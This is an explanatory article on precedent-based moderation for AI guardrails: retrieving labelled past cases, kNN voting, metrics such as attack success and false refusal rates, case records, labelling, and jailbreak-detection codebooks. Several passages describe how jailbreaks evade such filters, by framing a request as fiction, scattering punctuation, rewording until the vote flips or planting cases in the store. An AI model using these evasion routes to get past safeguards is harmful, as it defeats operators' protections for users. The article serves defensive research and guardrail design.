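# Precedent-based moderation: using retrieved past cases to decide and justify AI safety decisions

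## What it means to moderate by precedent

Precedent-based moderation is a way of deciding whether to allow a piece of content, or a request to an AI system, by looking up similar past cases and using their outcomes. These past cases, called precedents, are kept in a searchable collection, the precedent store, with a recorded outcome for each, such as "allowed" or "blocked". The name comes from the common law, the legal tradition of England and the United States, in which courts base their decisions partly on earlier judgments.

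The idea is a few years old. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), a language model compared a new comment in an online community with comments a moderator had earlier kept or removed, and judged which of those decisions were relevant. Larger systems followed at Meta and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Meta's *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model retrieved examples to read, and Xiaohongshu's *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used stored cases as votes on new posts.

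When such a system protects an AI model, it works as a guardrail, a separate model or filter that allows or blocks the AI model's inputs or outputs. A chatbot may also refuse a request because of its own safety training. The guardrail is an extra layer that its operator can change without modifying the chatbot.

### A request for a phishing email

Suppose a user types "Write me a sample phishing email", and the store holds two relevant precedents. Phishing messages impersonate a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money. In the first precedent, the bank case, a user wanted a ready-to-send email aimed at a real bank's customers, and the recorded outcome is "blocked". In the second, the training case, a user wanted an example for staff training, with notes pointing out the warning signs, and the recorded outcome is "allowed".

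The system first turns the new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings x and c as arrows in space and equals (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖). The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

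The system then retrieves the closest stored cases, whose embeddings it has already computed. In a large store, it usually uses approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is faster but has a small risk of missing the closest case. Lu and colleagues searched 40,000 cases this way and took the 16 nearest. The phishing request might score 0.84 against the bank case and 0.82 against the training case (both figures are invented).

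The decision now depends on the design. A k nearest neighbours (kNN) system takes a vote among the labels of the k most similar cases. With k = 1, it blocks the request on a margin of 0.02, which may reflect only wording. With k = 2, the vote is tied. A retrieval-augmented classifier is a model that receives the retrieved cases along with the new input and outputs a label. It might allow the request because it includes no real bank, or block it because it doesn't mention training.

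The system then gives a reason, such as "blocked: similar to the bank case", and writes a log entry. A useful entry contains the request, the retrieved cases with their similarity scores, the decision, the reason and the time. It also needs the cases' labels at the time of the decision, because someone may change them later.

The new request is hard to decide because it mentions neither of the two facts that separate the precedents, a real target and explanatory notes. The similarity score covers the whole text and gives no special weight to the facts that matter. Legal theory has the same problem. Precedent commits a decider to treat like cases alike, but Mazzoni and Failla (2026) observe in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that the hard part is deciding which features make two cases alike.

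Some users will also try to get past the filter with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce what its safety training or guardrail forbids. The user who wanted the bank email might ask for it as a page in a novel, or scatter punctuation through the request. The email would do the same damage, but the altered request's embedding may be farther from the bank case.

### Measuring a guardrail

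A guardrail can let harmful requests through or block harmless ones. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful attempts that get through, and the false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. Many papers report precision and recall instead, often combined into a single F1 score.

Suppose the guardrail receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and blocks 90 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Then suppose it receives 10,000 requests, still with only 100 harmful, and makes errors at the same rates.

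| Measure | Definition | 100 harmful in 1,000 | 100 harmful in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | harmful requests let through ÷ all harmful requests | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | harmful requests blocked ÷ all harmful requests | 90% | 90% |
| FRR | harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | harmful requests blocked ÷ all requests blocked | 67% | 15% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.77 | 0.26 |

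The guardrail is no worse in the last column, but more than five in six of the requests it blocks are now harmless. Precision and F1 are therefore poor guides to performance on real traffic unless the test set has a similar mix of harmful and harmless requests. One of the test sets Lu and colleagues used has 1,000 items in each of five categories, only one of which is "safe", so its mix is very different from that of ordinary chatbot traffic.

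Many guardrails output a score and block everything above a threshold. If the operator in the first scenario raises the threshold until the guardrail blocks 60 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones, precision rises to 86% and recall drops to 60%. Plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold gives a curve, which the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes as a single number. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.1 here, which is the share of requests that are harmful. Chen and colleagues chose AUPRC because it focuses on the harmful class, which suits data with classes of unequal size.

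If a system can pass doubtful cases to a person, its evaluation also needs a rule for scoring those referrals. Lu and colleagues use a strict one, counting each referral as a miss for the case's true class.

### Two other ways to build a guardrail

Many guardrails make decisions without looking anything up. The traditional kind is a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Such a classifier never receives the safety policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so it has to infer the policy from what the labelled examples have in common.

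A precedent-based guardrail has to compete with existing guardrails, which can work very well. The guardrail in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on production traffic with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added 3.5% to the computing power needed. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so wrongful refusals made up at most that share of traffic. Testers found no universal jailbreak (one attack that works across many questions) that got the model to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

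The drawback is that updates are slow. The production guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) is retrained from the base model for each new kind of threat, using all the data kept so far. The new version goes live only if its F1 on the new threat reaches 95 out of 100 and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by at most 5 points. If its F1 on the new threat is below 90, the round starts again with regenerated data. In the remaining cases, the model goes through a stage of reinforcement learning meant to repair it. The check on earlier threats is worth having in any system, since a new precedent can also disrupt old decisions.

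The other alternative is a language model that reads a written policy every time it decides. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion and its reasoning, so a developer can change the model's behaviour by editing the policy. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it, and that reading a policy each time takes a lot of time and computing power.

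Models also have trouble with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with policies of about twenty rules each and asked them to list exactly which rules each conversation broke. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules stood alone, 35.3% when exceptions and conditions were added, and 12.9% when the policy was rewritten in an invented vocabulary. Stronger models have come out since, and listing every broken rule is harder than deciding whether to allow or block a conversation. Still, moderation policies do contain exceptions, such as one for staff training in a ban on phishing emails.

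Past cases can fill in what a written rule leaves open. Mazzoni and Failla measured this with two models, Jev and Laya, which take ordinary text as input but return a fixed choice or a score. They gave both models the complete rules, then added the five most similar past decisions. On sentences judged under Facebook's hate-speech policy, adding the decisions raised Jev's share of exactly right outcomes from 29.4% to 51.6% and Laya's from 6.2% to 15.5%. On comments from six large Reddit communities, Jev gained 12 points and Laya lost 1.4. The benefit seems to depend a good deal on which model is used.

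Precedents can also replace a long policy prompt. In *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) built an image guardrail that retrieves precedents because, they argue, a prompt containing every policy becomes unwieldy and irrelevant policies distract the model. With GPT-4o, F1 was 0.726 using retrieved precedents and 0.584 using a prompt with all eleven policies. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so the size of that gain is out of date, but the argument about long prompts may well hold for newer models.

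### Vocabulary from the courts

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) adopts a dictionary definition of a legal precedent as an earlier case that "may be taken as an example or rule for subsequent cases". Lawyers call the practice of following past decisions stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided. Caputo, citing the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, considers it core to the concept that judges must sometimes follow decisions they think are wrong. A precedent is binding if the decider must follow its outcome once it is found to apply, and advisory if the decider sees it but may disregard it.

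The only part of a judgment that binds later courts is the reason that decided the case, the ratio decidendi. That reason can be hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives a well-known example, in which someone fell ill after drinking from a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The ruling might cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The bank case is just as open to interpretation, because the label "blocked" doesn't show whether the moderators blocked that email because it was ready to send, because it targeted a real bank's customers, or because it was phishing at all, in which case the training case contradicts the decision.

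Distinguishing means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs in a way that matters. When a court distinguishes a precedent, its new ruling must keep the factors that decided the earlier case, add at least one more, and still support the earlier result. A ruling in the training case can meet these requirements by keeping the factor "phishing email", adding "annotated for staff training", and leaving the bank case blocked. Researchers in AI and law have built formal models of such constraints.

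Overruling means declaring that a precedent was wrong or no longer holds. In a precedent store, someone would overrule a case by relabelling or withdrawing it. In the courts, only some judges can overrule precedents. Lower courts must follow higher ones, and appeal courts can usually depart from their own decisions only in certain circumstances.

A precedent store has no such hierarchy unless its designers build one. In the system of Lu and colleagues, every retrieved case that is similar enough to the new post counts as one vote, regardless of who labelled it. Any labelled example in a typical store can also influence the next decision, whereas courts are more selective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most court cases are decided on the facts, and only those that settle a disputed point of law create precedent.

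### Three promises

Supporters of moderating by precedent argue that its decisions can be audited and contested, and that the system can be updated quickly. Developers usually advertise auditability and quick updates. The argument for contestability comes more from the comparison with law, since a person who knows which case counted against them has something specific to argue about.

An auditable system must let an outsider take a log entry, rerun the decision on the case store as it was at the time, and get the same cases and outcome. The cited cases must also have affected the decision, so if the bank case was the reason for blocking the phishing request, removing or relabelling it should change the result. A rerun can fail because retrieval varies. When Lu and colleagues used general-purpose language models to condense each post before embedding, the five nearest cases changed over five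 runs for 7.6% to 22.6% of posts, depending on the model and on whether the posts were safe. With their own specially trained extractor, the cases never changed. Mazzoni and Failla warn that old decisions may carry old biases into new ones, and that recording where a case came from exposes this risk without removing it.

A decision is contestable if the user can find out which precedent it rested on, argue that the precedent does not apply or was wrong, and get an answer from someone with the power to change the outcome. A successful challenge should also help the next person who makes the same request.

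Speed should be measured as the time from the discovery of a new attack until the guardrail blocks it and its reworded versions without raising the FRR. Chen and colleagues estimate that changing their store takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. Updating a precedent store should also be compared with editing a written policy, because OpenAI updates the policies of its internal policy-reading model in production in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier.

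The best evidence so far comes from Lu and colleagues, who changed the policy for a set of 50,000 posts so that 10,000 of them received new labels. Once the case store had the new labels, the retrieval system's average recall across the four risk levels fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a fine-tuned classifier's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. But this was a planned revision with expert labels ready for the affected cases, whereas a new jailbreak comes without labels and its author can reword it as soon as the first version stops working.

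## What a stored case contains and how it gets its label

The simplest precedent is a piece of content with a label, which is enough for a vote among similar cases. Audits, appeals and policy changes need more information. The case record is everything the store keeps about one precedent. The table shows what a full record of the bank case might contain, with invented details.

| Field | Record of the bank case | What the field makes possible |
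|---|---|---|
| Content | The full text of the request | Retrieving the case when a similar request arrives |
| Label | Blocked | Using the case as a vote or an example |
| Reason | Ready to send, and aimed at a real bank's customers | Distinguishing the case from requests without those features |
| Policy | Fraud policy, version 3 | Finding the cases that need another look when the policy changes |
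| Source | A report from the bank | Withdrawing a whole batch if its source proves unreliable |
| Date | 4 March 2026 | Rebuilding the store as it stood on a given day |
| Reviewer | Two fraud analysts, who agreed | Judging how far to trust the label, and knowing who can change it |

The European Union already collects similar records. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms submit a "statement of reasons" to a public database when they restrict a user's content or account. The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires them to describe the facts they relied on (up to 5,000 characters) and to explain separately why the content breaks the law or the platform's terms (up to 2,000). The sample record also gives the date of the content, the date the decision took effect, the source of the complaint and whether software made all or part of the decision.

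Separating the facts from the explanation would also help in a precedent store. If a decision was wrong, the next reviewer could see whether the moderator had missed something in the content or misapplied the rule. But a statement of reasons would make a poor precedent, because the sample record has no field for the text or image, and the Commission tells platforms to leave out personal data. A precedent store needs the content, or at least a close description of it, to compute an embedding, so it may have to keep users' private requests for years.

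When a moderator relabels a case, the store should keep the old label and the dates when it applied. Otherwise nobody can rerun a decision from before the change.

### A guardrail that adds reasons to labels

Most labelled datasets have no reasons in them. The image guardrail that Yang and colleagues built at UCLA and Amazon in 2025 adds them automatically. Each finished precedent is a tuple, or ordered list:

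pd = (x, y, l, r, p)

Here x is the image, y a caption, l the label, r a rationale for the label, and p the policy with its definition. The tuple does not include a source, date or reviewer.

People label the images, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, generates the captions and rationales. The model first describes the image. It then receives the policy's definition, answers yes or no on whether the image violates the policy, and gives a rationale. If the answer matches the human label, the case goes into the store.

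The model never receives the human label before it writes the rationale. Yang and colleagues found that a model produced far fewer made-up rationales when it explained its own prediction than when it had to justify a label someone else had chosen.

If the model's answer is wrong, the system prompts the model again, stating that its analysis was incorrect, repeating the old caption, and asking whether the caption omitted anything relevant to the policy or misidentified an object. The prompt focuses on the caption because the researchers had noticed that these errors often came from captions that left out an important detail. The model revises the caption, answers again and writes a new rationale. In one example, the revised caption mentioned a man's hand on a woman's legs, which the original had left out. The system stores the case if the new answer matches the label and drops it otherwise.

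This critique-and-revise loop raised the share of labelled images that became precedents from 74.7% to 90.2%. Accuracy on the test images rose from 79.3% to 84.2%.

The loop also weakens the safeguard against made-up rationales. The question has only two possible answers, so a model that is told its first answer was wrong can infer the right one. Its second rationale may then be the after-the-fact justification the researchers wanted to avoid. The 9.8% of images that never become precedents are those on which the model still disagrees with people after this strong hint. Precedents would probably be most useful for images like these, so an operator would do better to have a person write the missing reasons than to drop the cases.

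### What the stored cases added

The researchers tested the guardrail on *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a set of about 10,000 real and AI-generated images sorted under eleven policies. The main test used only 16 labelled images per policy. That was enough for GPT-4o to do better than it did with a prompt containing all the policies, and it raised Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 from 0.569 to 0.691. Both models are now old, so the size of the gains is out of date.

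The differences between policies may last longer. Precedents seem to help most where a policy departs from common sense. With precedents, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.290 to 0.659 on spam and from 0.273 to 0.743 on health, but fell from 0.787 to 0.768 on sexual content. GPT-4o could already recognise sexual images fairly well. The health policy covers pictures of treatment and disease prevention, which few people would call unsafe, so a model can hardly predict where it applies without examples.

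Yang and colleagues also tested how well the system handles a new policy. They trained it on ten policies with 160 images each, gave it 16 images for an eleventh, and repeated this with each policy as the new one. They compared it with LlavaGuard, a guardrail fine-tuned on a fixed set of policies. On the new policies, the precedent-based system had an average F1 of 0.659, compared with 0.492 for LlavaGuard. It found 64.7% of the violations, compared with LlavaGuard's 35.9%, but its precision was lower, at 67.2% against 78.4%. The precedent-based system used both fine-tuning and retrieval, so its higher F1 can't be attributed to the stored precedents alone.

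### A model's reasons and a judge's reasons

When a new image arrives, the guardrail retrieves a similar precedent and adds its policy and rationale to the model's prompt. In a test on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, adding both raised F1 by 17.0 points, while the policy alone raised it by 15.4 and the rationale alone by 15.0. The two fields overlap a good deal, perhaps because a rationale often repeats the policy's wording.

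The paper's example of a precedent is an image of a hand holding a pill bottle with the word "Drugs" on it, labeled as a violation of the policy on illegal activity. The rationale is that the bottle suggests drug use, "which is an illegal activity". But taking pills from a bottle is usually legal. The rationale doesn't explain how this image differs from a pharmacy advertisement, so a model that relied on it could block both.

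A court's judgment is supposed to set out the facts, identify the legal issue and explain why the facts lead to the result. Caputo writes that the judge's reasons inform future decision-makers who use the case as a precedent. A case stored with only a label doesn't give them those reasons.

A model's rationale only partly fills the gap, because the people who chose the label did not write it. Even when the model chooses the same label, its reasons may differ from theirs.

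The obvious remedy is to have the people who label cases write the reasons. This takes much more of their time, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) cites psychological research showing that people often can't accurately report how they made a decision. This is presumably true of judges too, but a judge's stated reason is useful even if it omits part of what influenced the judge, because lawyers can challenge it on appeal and later courts have to address it. A written reason in a precedent store would be useful in the same way if moderators had to follow it or explain why they hadn't.

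### Who has the authority to label

Anyone with access to a precedent store can label its cases, whereas judges are appointed by law. The choice of labeller matters most in borderline cases, where principles conflict. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each label as an interpretation in which the annotator decides which principle takes priority. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) found that annotators ranked the same principles differently, and compared them to judges who exercise discretion without a shared framework.

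Researchers may label a research dataset themselves. Three *UnsafeBench* researchers labelled its images, partly to spare other people from seeing them. Two of them judged each image, the third joined in when they disagreed, and the majority decided the label.

The policies behind those labels also have mixed origins. The definitions in Yang and colleagues' case records begin with OpenAI's 2022 rules for its image generator, DALL·E. The rest is a list of examples generated by a language model, Vicuna-33B, which put nail-biting under self-harm and hygiene under health. Qu and colleagues note that OpenAI changed its rules in January 2024. An operator who fills a new store with these images therefore adopts another company's old policy and a model's examples of what it covers. A policy field that gives the version and its author would at least make this visible.

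An operator can also take labels from an existing classifier, which takes little effort but risks mislabeling cases. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three image classifiers with the consensus of two people on 400 images. The best classifier matched the consensus on 89.2% of the images and the worst on 59.0%. If a store took its labels from the worst classifier, about four in ten would be wrong by the human standard.

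*Case Law Grounding* used moderators' past decisions. These have a better claim to authority because the community or company has already given moderators the job of making them, but the decisions can carry over old biases.

### Case repositories

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the University of Washington proposed a more deliberate process, in which experts would identify what matters in a case and members of the public would judge it. They tried the idea on requests for legal advice, where the question is what kind of answer a chatbot should give, not just whether to allow the request.

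The 33 seed cases came from a Reddit forum for legal questions and from legal practice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and runs ads asks what the company's legal strategy should include.

In August 2023, the group held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers and academics. The experts looked at seed cases and five types of response: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which responses were appropriate and which features of the case, called dimensions, affected their choice. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play its games and what data it collects.

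The University of Washington group's blog post, *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, lists 28 dimensions, including the user's legal knowledge, what is at stake and whether the user has given enough information. The later paper on the workshops, *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), reports seven workshops and 25 dimensions.

Some dimensions concern facts that a user may never mention. One expert gave the example of someone charged with drunk driving who is in the United States under DACA, a programme that gives some people who arrived as children protection from deportation. A conviction could lead to deportation, and that risk would change the whole legal strategy, but a chatbot is unlikely to ask about immigration status. A case record that contains only the user's message can therefore lack the most important fact.

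GPT-4 then generated variants, given a seed case, one dimension and the number of new cases to write. For the game company and the dimension "ad providers' data collection practices", it wrote three versions, in which the ad providers collect no data, collect it but keep it to themselves, or share it with the company. If people judge the three differently, the store contains evidence that the ad providers' data practices matter, which a single labelled case can't provide. Some guardrails pair a harmful request with a similar harmless one for much the same reason.

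Members of the public would then edit confusing variants. They would also rate the responses to each case on three five-point scales: how appropriate the response is, how likely it is to harm the rater, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. Feng and colleagues warn that a case makes a weak precedent if people have no firm view about the outcome or if key details are missing.

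The University of Washington group argues on its project website that people who disagree with a precedent may still accept it if they consider the process legitimate, as voters accept an election result. This is a serious answer to the question of authority, but the group was still piloting its collection of public ratings and gives no results. The group defines a complete entry as including both a case and a judgement, so the repository still consisted mostly of carefully prepared cases without judgements.

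Cheong and colleagues also report "limited consensus" among the experts on how an AI system should respond, although most were comfortable with it giving general legal information. Experts who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personalised answers. A panel of frequent AI users might therefore produce a more permissive store of cases than a panel of sceptics with the same qualifications.

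Later work with experts has used cases to write rules. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes 19 workshops that OpenAI organised with outside researchers. In these workshops, nine mental health experts sorted example queries and helped design policies for a chatbot's answers.

### When annotators disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with a kappa score, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

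Here pₒ is the share of cases on which annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The UnsafeBench annotators, who chose between "safe", "unsafe" and "not applicable", scored 0.47. The final mix of labels suggests a chance agreement of about 37%, which would mean they agreed on about two thirds of cases.

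Labels also vary between models. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons, and every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the responses. The models included GPT-4o and several small Qwen models, so labels from newer models may conflict less often. Still, an operator who switched models could change a noticeable share of the labels without changing the policy.

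The same researchers distinguish three causes of disagreement, which call for different remedies. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels to find out what influenced those labels. Some annotators had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because of the user's message, even when the chatbot had responded safely. These labels need correcting. Others marked a response as unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't make clear whether that was acceptable. This calls for clarifying the policy and rechecking similar cases.

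The third cause is a difference in values. For example, college-educated annotators as a group considered it unsafe for a chatbot to suggest tea for a cough, while those with less education considered it safe. Better instructions won't remove this kind of disagreement, so someone has to decide whose view the store should follow. Oesterling and colleagues caution against using such group patterns to predict an individual's view.

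A majority vote reduces all three to a label. It also gives a case with a 51 to 49 vote the same label as a unanimous one, which does the most damage in borderline cases. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Disagreement was greatest on prompts in the middle and upper-middle part of the scale, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so ordinary traffic would contain less disagreement, but moderators most need precedents for borderline requests.

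A store could keep the individual votes on each case, so that the system can send a new request to a person when the votes on the closest precedent were nearly evenly split. Appeal courts do something similar when they publish dissenting opinions, where later judges can see that the question was difficult and read the other side's argument.

### Starting with few cases

A new store will often have no case similar to the request, and a poor match can be worse than none. When Yang and colleagues gave LLaVA randomly chosen examples along with the policy definitions, its F1 was 0.336, compared with 0.552 for the definitions alone and 0.613 for retrieved precedents. A minimum similarity score keeps out irrelevant cases, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 improved F1 by 2.4 points when the system compared images. In a small store, however, a higher minimum leaves more requests without any precedent.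 Performance also improved each time the researchers increased the number of labelled images per policy, from 16 to 160 and then to 640.

When no precedent settles a question, Caputo writes, citing the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, judges weigh the competing interests, and their decision becomes a new precedent. A guardrail also needs a way to decide requests with no close match, such as a written policy or a human moderator. Feng and colleagues suggest adding such requests to the repository as new cases.

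The operator has to decide who labels the stored cases. If a model decides a new kind of request and its answer is stored before a person checks it, one mistake can become the precedent for every later request like it. If a reviewer field marked these cases "model only", the operator could exclude them from later decisions until a person had checked them.

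## Deciding by nearest neighbours

The simplest way to use a store of labelled precedents is to let the most similar ones vote. No language model has to read the cases, and anyone who has the neighbours' labels and similarity scores can check the result with a calculator. A k nearest neighbours system usually works like this:

1. It embeds the new request and retrieves the k stored cases with the highest cosine similarity.
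2. If even the closest case falls below a minimum similarity, it abstains and passes the request to a person or another model.
3. Otherwise, it combines the k labels into a score.
4. It blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold.

### Three ways to count

Let sᵢ be the similarity of stored case i to the new request, and let yᵢ be 1 if that case is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. In a plain vote, the score is the share of unsafe cases among the k neighbours:

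p = (1/k) Σ yᵢ

A threshold of 0.5 makes this a majority vote. A case that barely made it into the top k counts as much as a near-copy of the request.

A weighted vote gives closer cases more influence:

p = Σ yᵢ exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sᵢ/T)

Both sums run over the k neighbours. The temperature T controls how fast a case's influence falls as its similarity falls. With T = 0.05, a case that is 0.05 less similar than another has about 37% of the other's weight. When T is very small, the closest case determines the decision, and when T is very large, all k neighbours count almost equally, as in a plain vote.

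The last method uses only unsafe cases and looks only at the closest one:

m = max sᵢ, over all unsafe cases

The system blocks the request if m reaches a threshold τ. The store is then a list of known attacks, with no precedents for allowing anything. The earlier training case doesn't help a user who wants a phishing example for staff training, because the calculation doesn't include safe cases.

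### One new case can change the result

Suppose k is 5 and T is 0.05, and the table shows the five cases closest to a new request. The weights are relative to the closest case, which keeps the numbers small and doesn't affect the shares.

| Similarity | Label | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | Unsafe | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | Safe | 0.55 |
| 0.86 | Unsafe | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | Safe | 0.11 |
| 0.79 | Safe | 0.09 |

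Two of the five cases are unsafe, so a plain vote allows the request. In the weighted vote, the unsafe cases have 1.37 of a total weight of 2.12, a share of about 0.65, so the system blocks the request.

Now a moderator adds a safe case with a similarity of 0.93 and a relative weight of 1.49. It pushes the case with a similarity of 0.79 out of the top five. The unsafe share falls to 1.37 out of 3.52, or about 0.39, so the weighted vote allows the request. The highest-similarity rule still gives a score of 0.91, because the new case is safe.

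This is the quick update that supporters of precedent promise, and it is also why an attacker might try to plant cases in the store.

The settings can matter as much as the cases. If T were 0.5, the unsafe share in the original example would be 0.43, and the weighted vote would allow the request too. If k were 3, the plain vote would be two to one for blocking. A reviewer therefore can't rerun the decision from a log entry that lists the neighbours but omits k, T and the threshold.

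### What theory guarantees

In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a famous result about the rule that copies the label of the single nearest case. They compared it with the best possible rule, which knows exactly how likely each label is for each request. Even that rule makes some mistakes, because identical-looking requests sometimes have different correct labels. If R* is its error rate and R₁ is the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule, then with an unlimited number of stored cases:

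R* ≤ R₁ ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

If the best possible rule is wrong 5% of the time, copying the nearest label is wrong at most 9.5% of the time.

The proof in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Bloch, 2020) relies on the nearest case becoming almost identical to the request as the store grows. Their labels are then like two independent verdicts on the same request. If 90% of such requests are unsafe, the two labels differ 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). The best rule always answers "unsafe" for these requests and is wrong 10% of the time. With k neighbours, the error rate is at most R*(1 + √(2/k)), where R* is the lowest possible error rate. For k = 5, this bound is 63% above R*.

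The proof assumes that the store is unlimited, that the chance of each label changes smoothly across requests, and that new requests come from the same source as the stored cases. Real stores are finite, and Bloch warns that the nearest case may be very far away, particularly in high dimensions, and embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

An adversary breaks the assumption about the source. The bound limits the average error rate, but someone writing a jailbreak can keep rewording it until the neighbours' vote is wrong. A system with a 5% error rate on ordinary traffic could then fail on nearly every request from that person.

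*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) studies this problem using the robustness radius, the shortest distance an input must move to change the classifier's output. It proves that if k stays fixed while the store grows, the radius shrinks to zero wherever both labels occur. This is because a crowded region with mixed labels always has some spot nearby where the k closest cases all happen to have the other label. Accuracy in the same region can still be high.

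Wang and colleagues could prove robustness only for a k that grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of cases. Ignoring constant factors, a store of 13,811 cases with 1,024-dimensional embeddings would need a k of about 11,600, or 84% of the store, so the outcome would hardly depend on the request. They agree that such values are too high to use.

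In their theorem, the attacker can shift an input by any small amount in any direction. Someone typing text can't control an embedding that precisely, so attacking a real store of cases is harder than the theorem implies.

Wang and colleagues instead delete cases that conflict with their neighbours, then use the single nearest remaining case. Under attack, this method did about as well as the ordinary rule, or better, on three datasets. But in a precedent store, it could delete one of two similar cases that moderators had deliberately decided differently, such as the bank case and the training case.

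### A list of 13,811 known attacks

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested the highest-similarity rule with a codebook, a fixed list of stored prompts, that contained 13,811 unsafe prompts in English. They started with 15,237 prompts from a public dataset, removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept a prompt if at least one of two guard models agreed that it was unsafe.

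They tested whether an English codebook could stop attacks in other languages, since a multilingual embedding model should place a sentence and its translation close together. They translated test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with two translation systems and compared the translations directly with the English codebook. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts the filter caught when they set the threshold to block about 1% of harmless ones.

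| Test set | Recall in English | Recall in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection set that supplied the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Second prompt-injection set | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad mix of unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation reduced performance surprisingly little, while the type of attack had a much larger effect. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, shows the same pattern. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In English, it was 0.993 on the second set and about 0.62 on Aegis.

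Alanova and colleagues attribute the gap to the two prompt-injection sets consisting mostly of familiar attack templates, while the other test sets are more varied. This doesn't explain the first row of the table, where the test prompts came from the same dataset as the codebook and the filter still missed about three quarters of them. The most likely reason is that many harmless prompts in that dataset also resemble the stored attacks, which forces the threshold up.

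The paper also reports that the filter cut successful jailbreaks on this first set by an average of 96.2% across three target models. That figure must come from a much looser threshold, because in one of the runs only 8 of 500 unsafe Russian prompts got past the filter, and the strict threshold would have let through almost 400. Loosening the threshold enough to catch 78% of this dataset's unsafe English prompts also meant blocking 28% of the harmless ones.

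A longer list did not solve the problem. In a separate test on the first set, going from a quarter of the codebook to all of it raised recall in English from 94.8% to 98.1%, but also raised the FRR from 63.2% to 80.1%. This is because adding an unsafe case can raise a request's highest similarity but never lower it, so with a fixed threshold, every addition makes the filter at least as strict as before. When the decision is a vote that includes safe cases, adding cases can correct errors in both directions.

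### Similar topic, different intent

The main weakness of all these methods is that requests with similar wording or topics can have very different intents, and the few words that reveal the intent may barely change the embedding. This is why the phishing request was hard to decide.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests a guardrail that stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples per task and takes a vote among the 13 nearest to the input, giving closer ones more weight. kNNGuard takes one vote using sentence embeddings and another using a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. One task was detecting whether a given passage supported an answer. With sentence embeddings, AUROC stayed between about 0.46 and 0.56, close to chance, even when the embedding model could read the entire text. A true answer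 and a false one about the same passage are usually too similar for this kind of comparison to distinguish.

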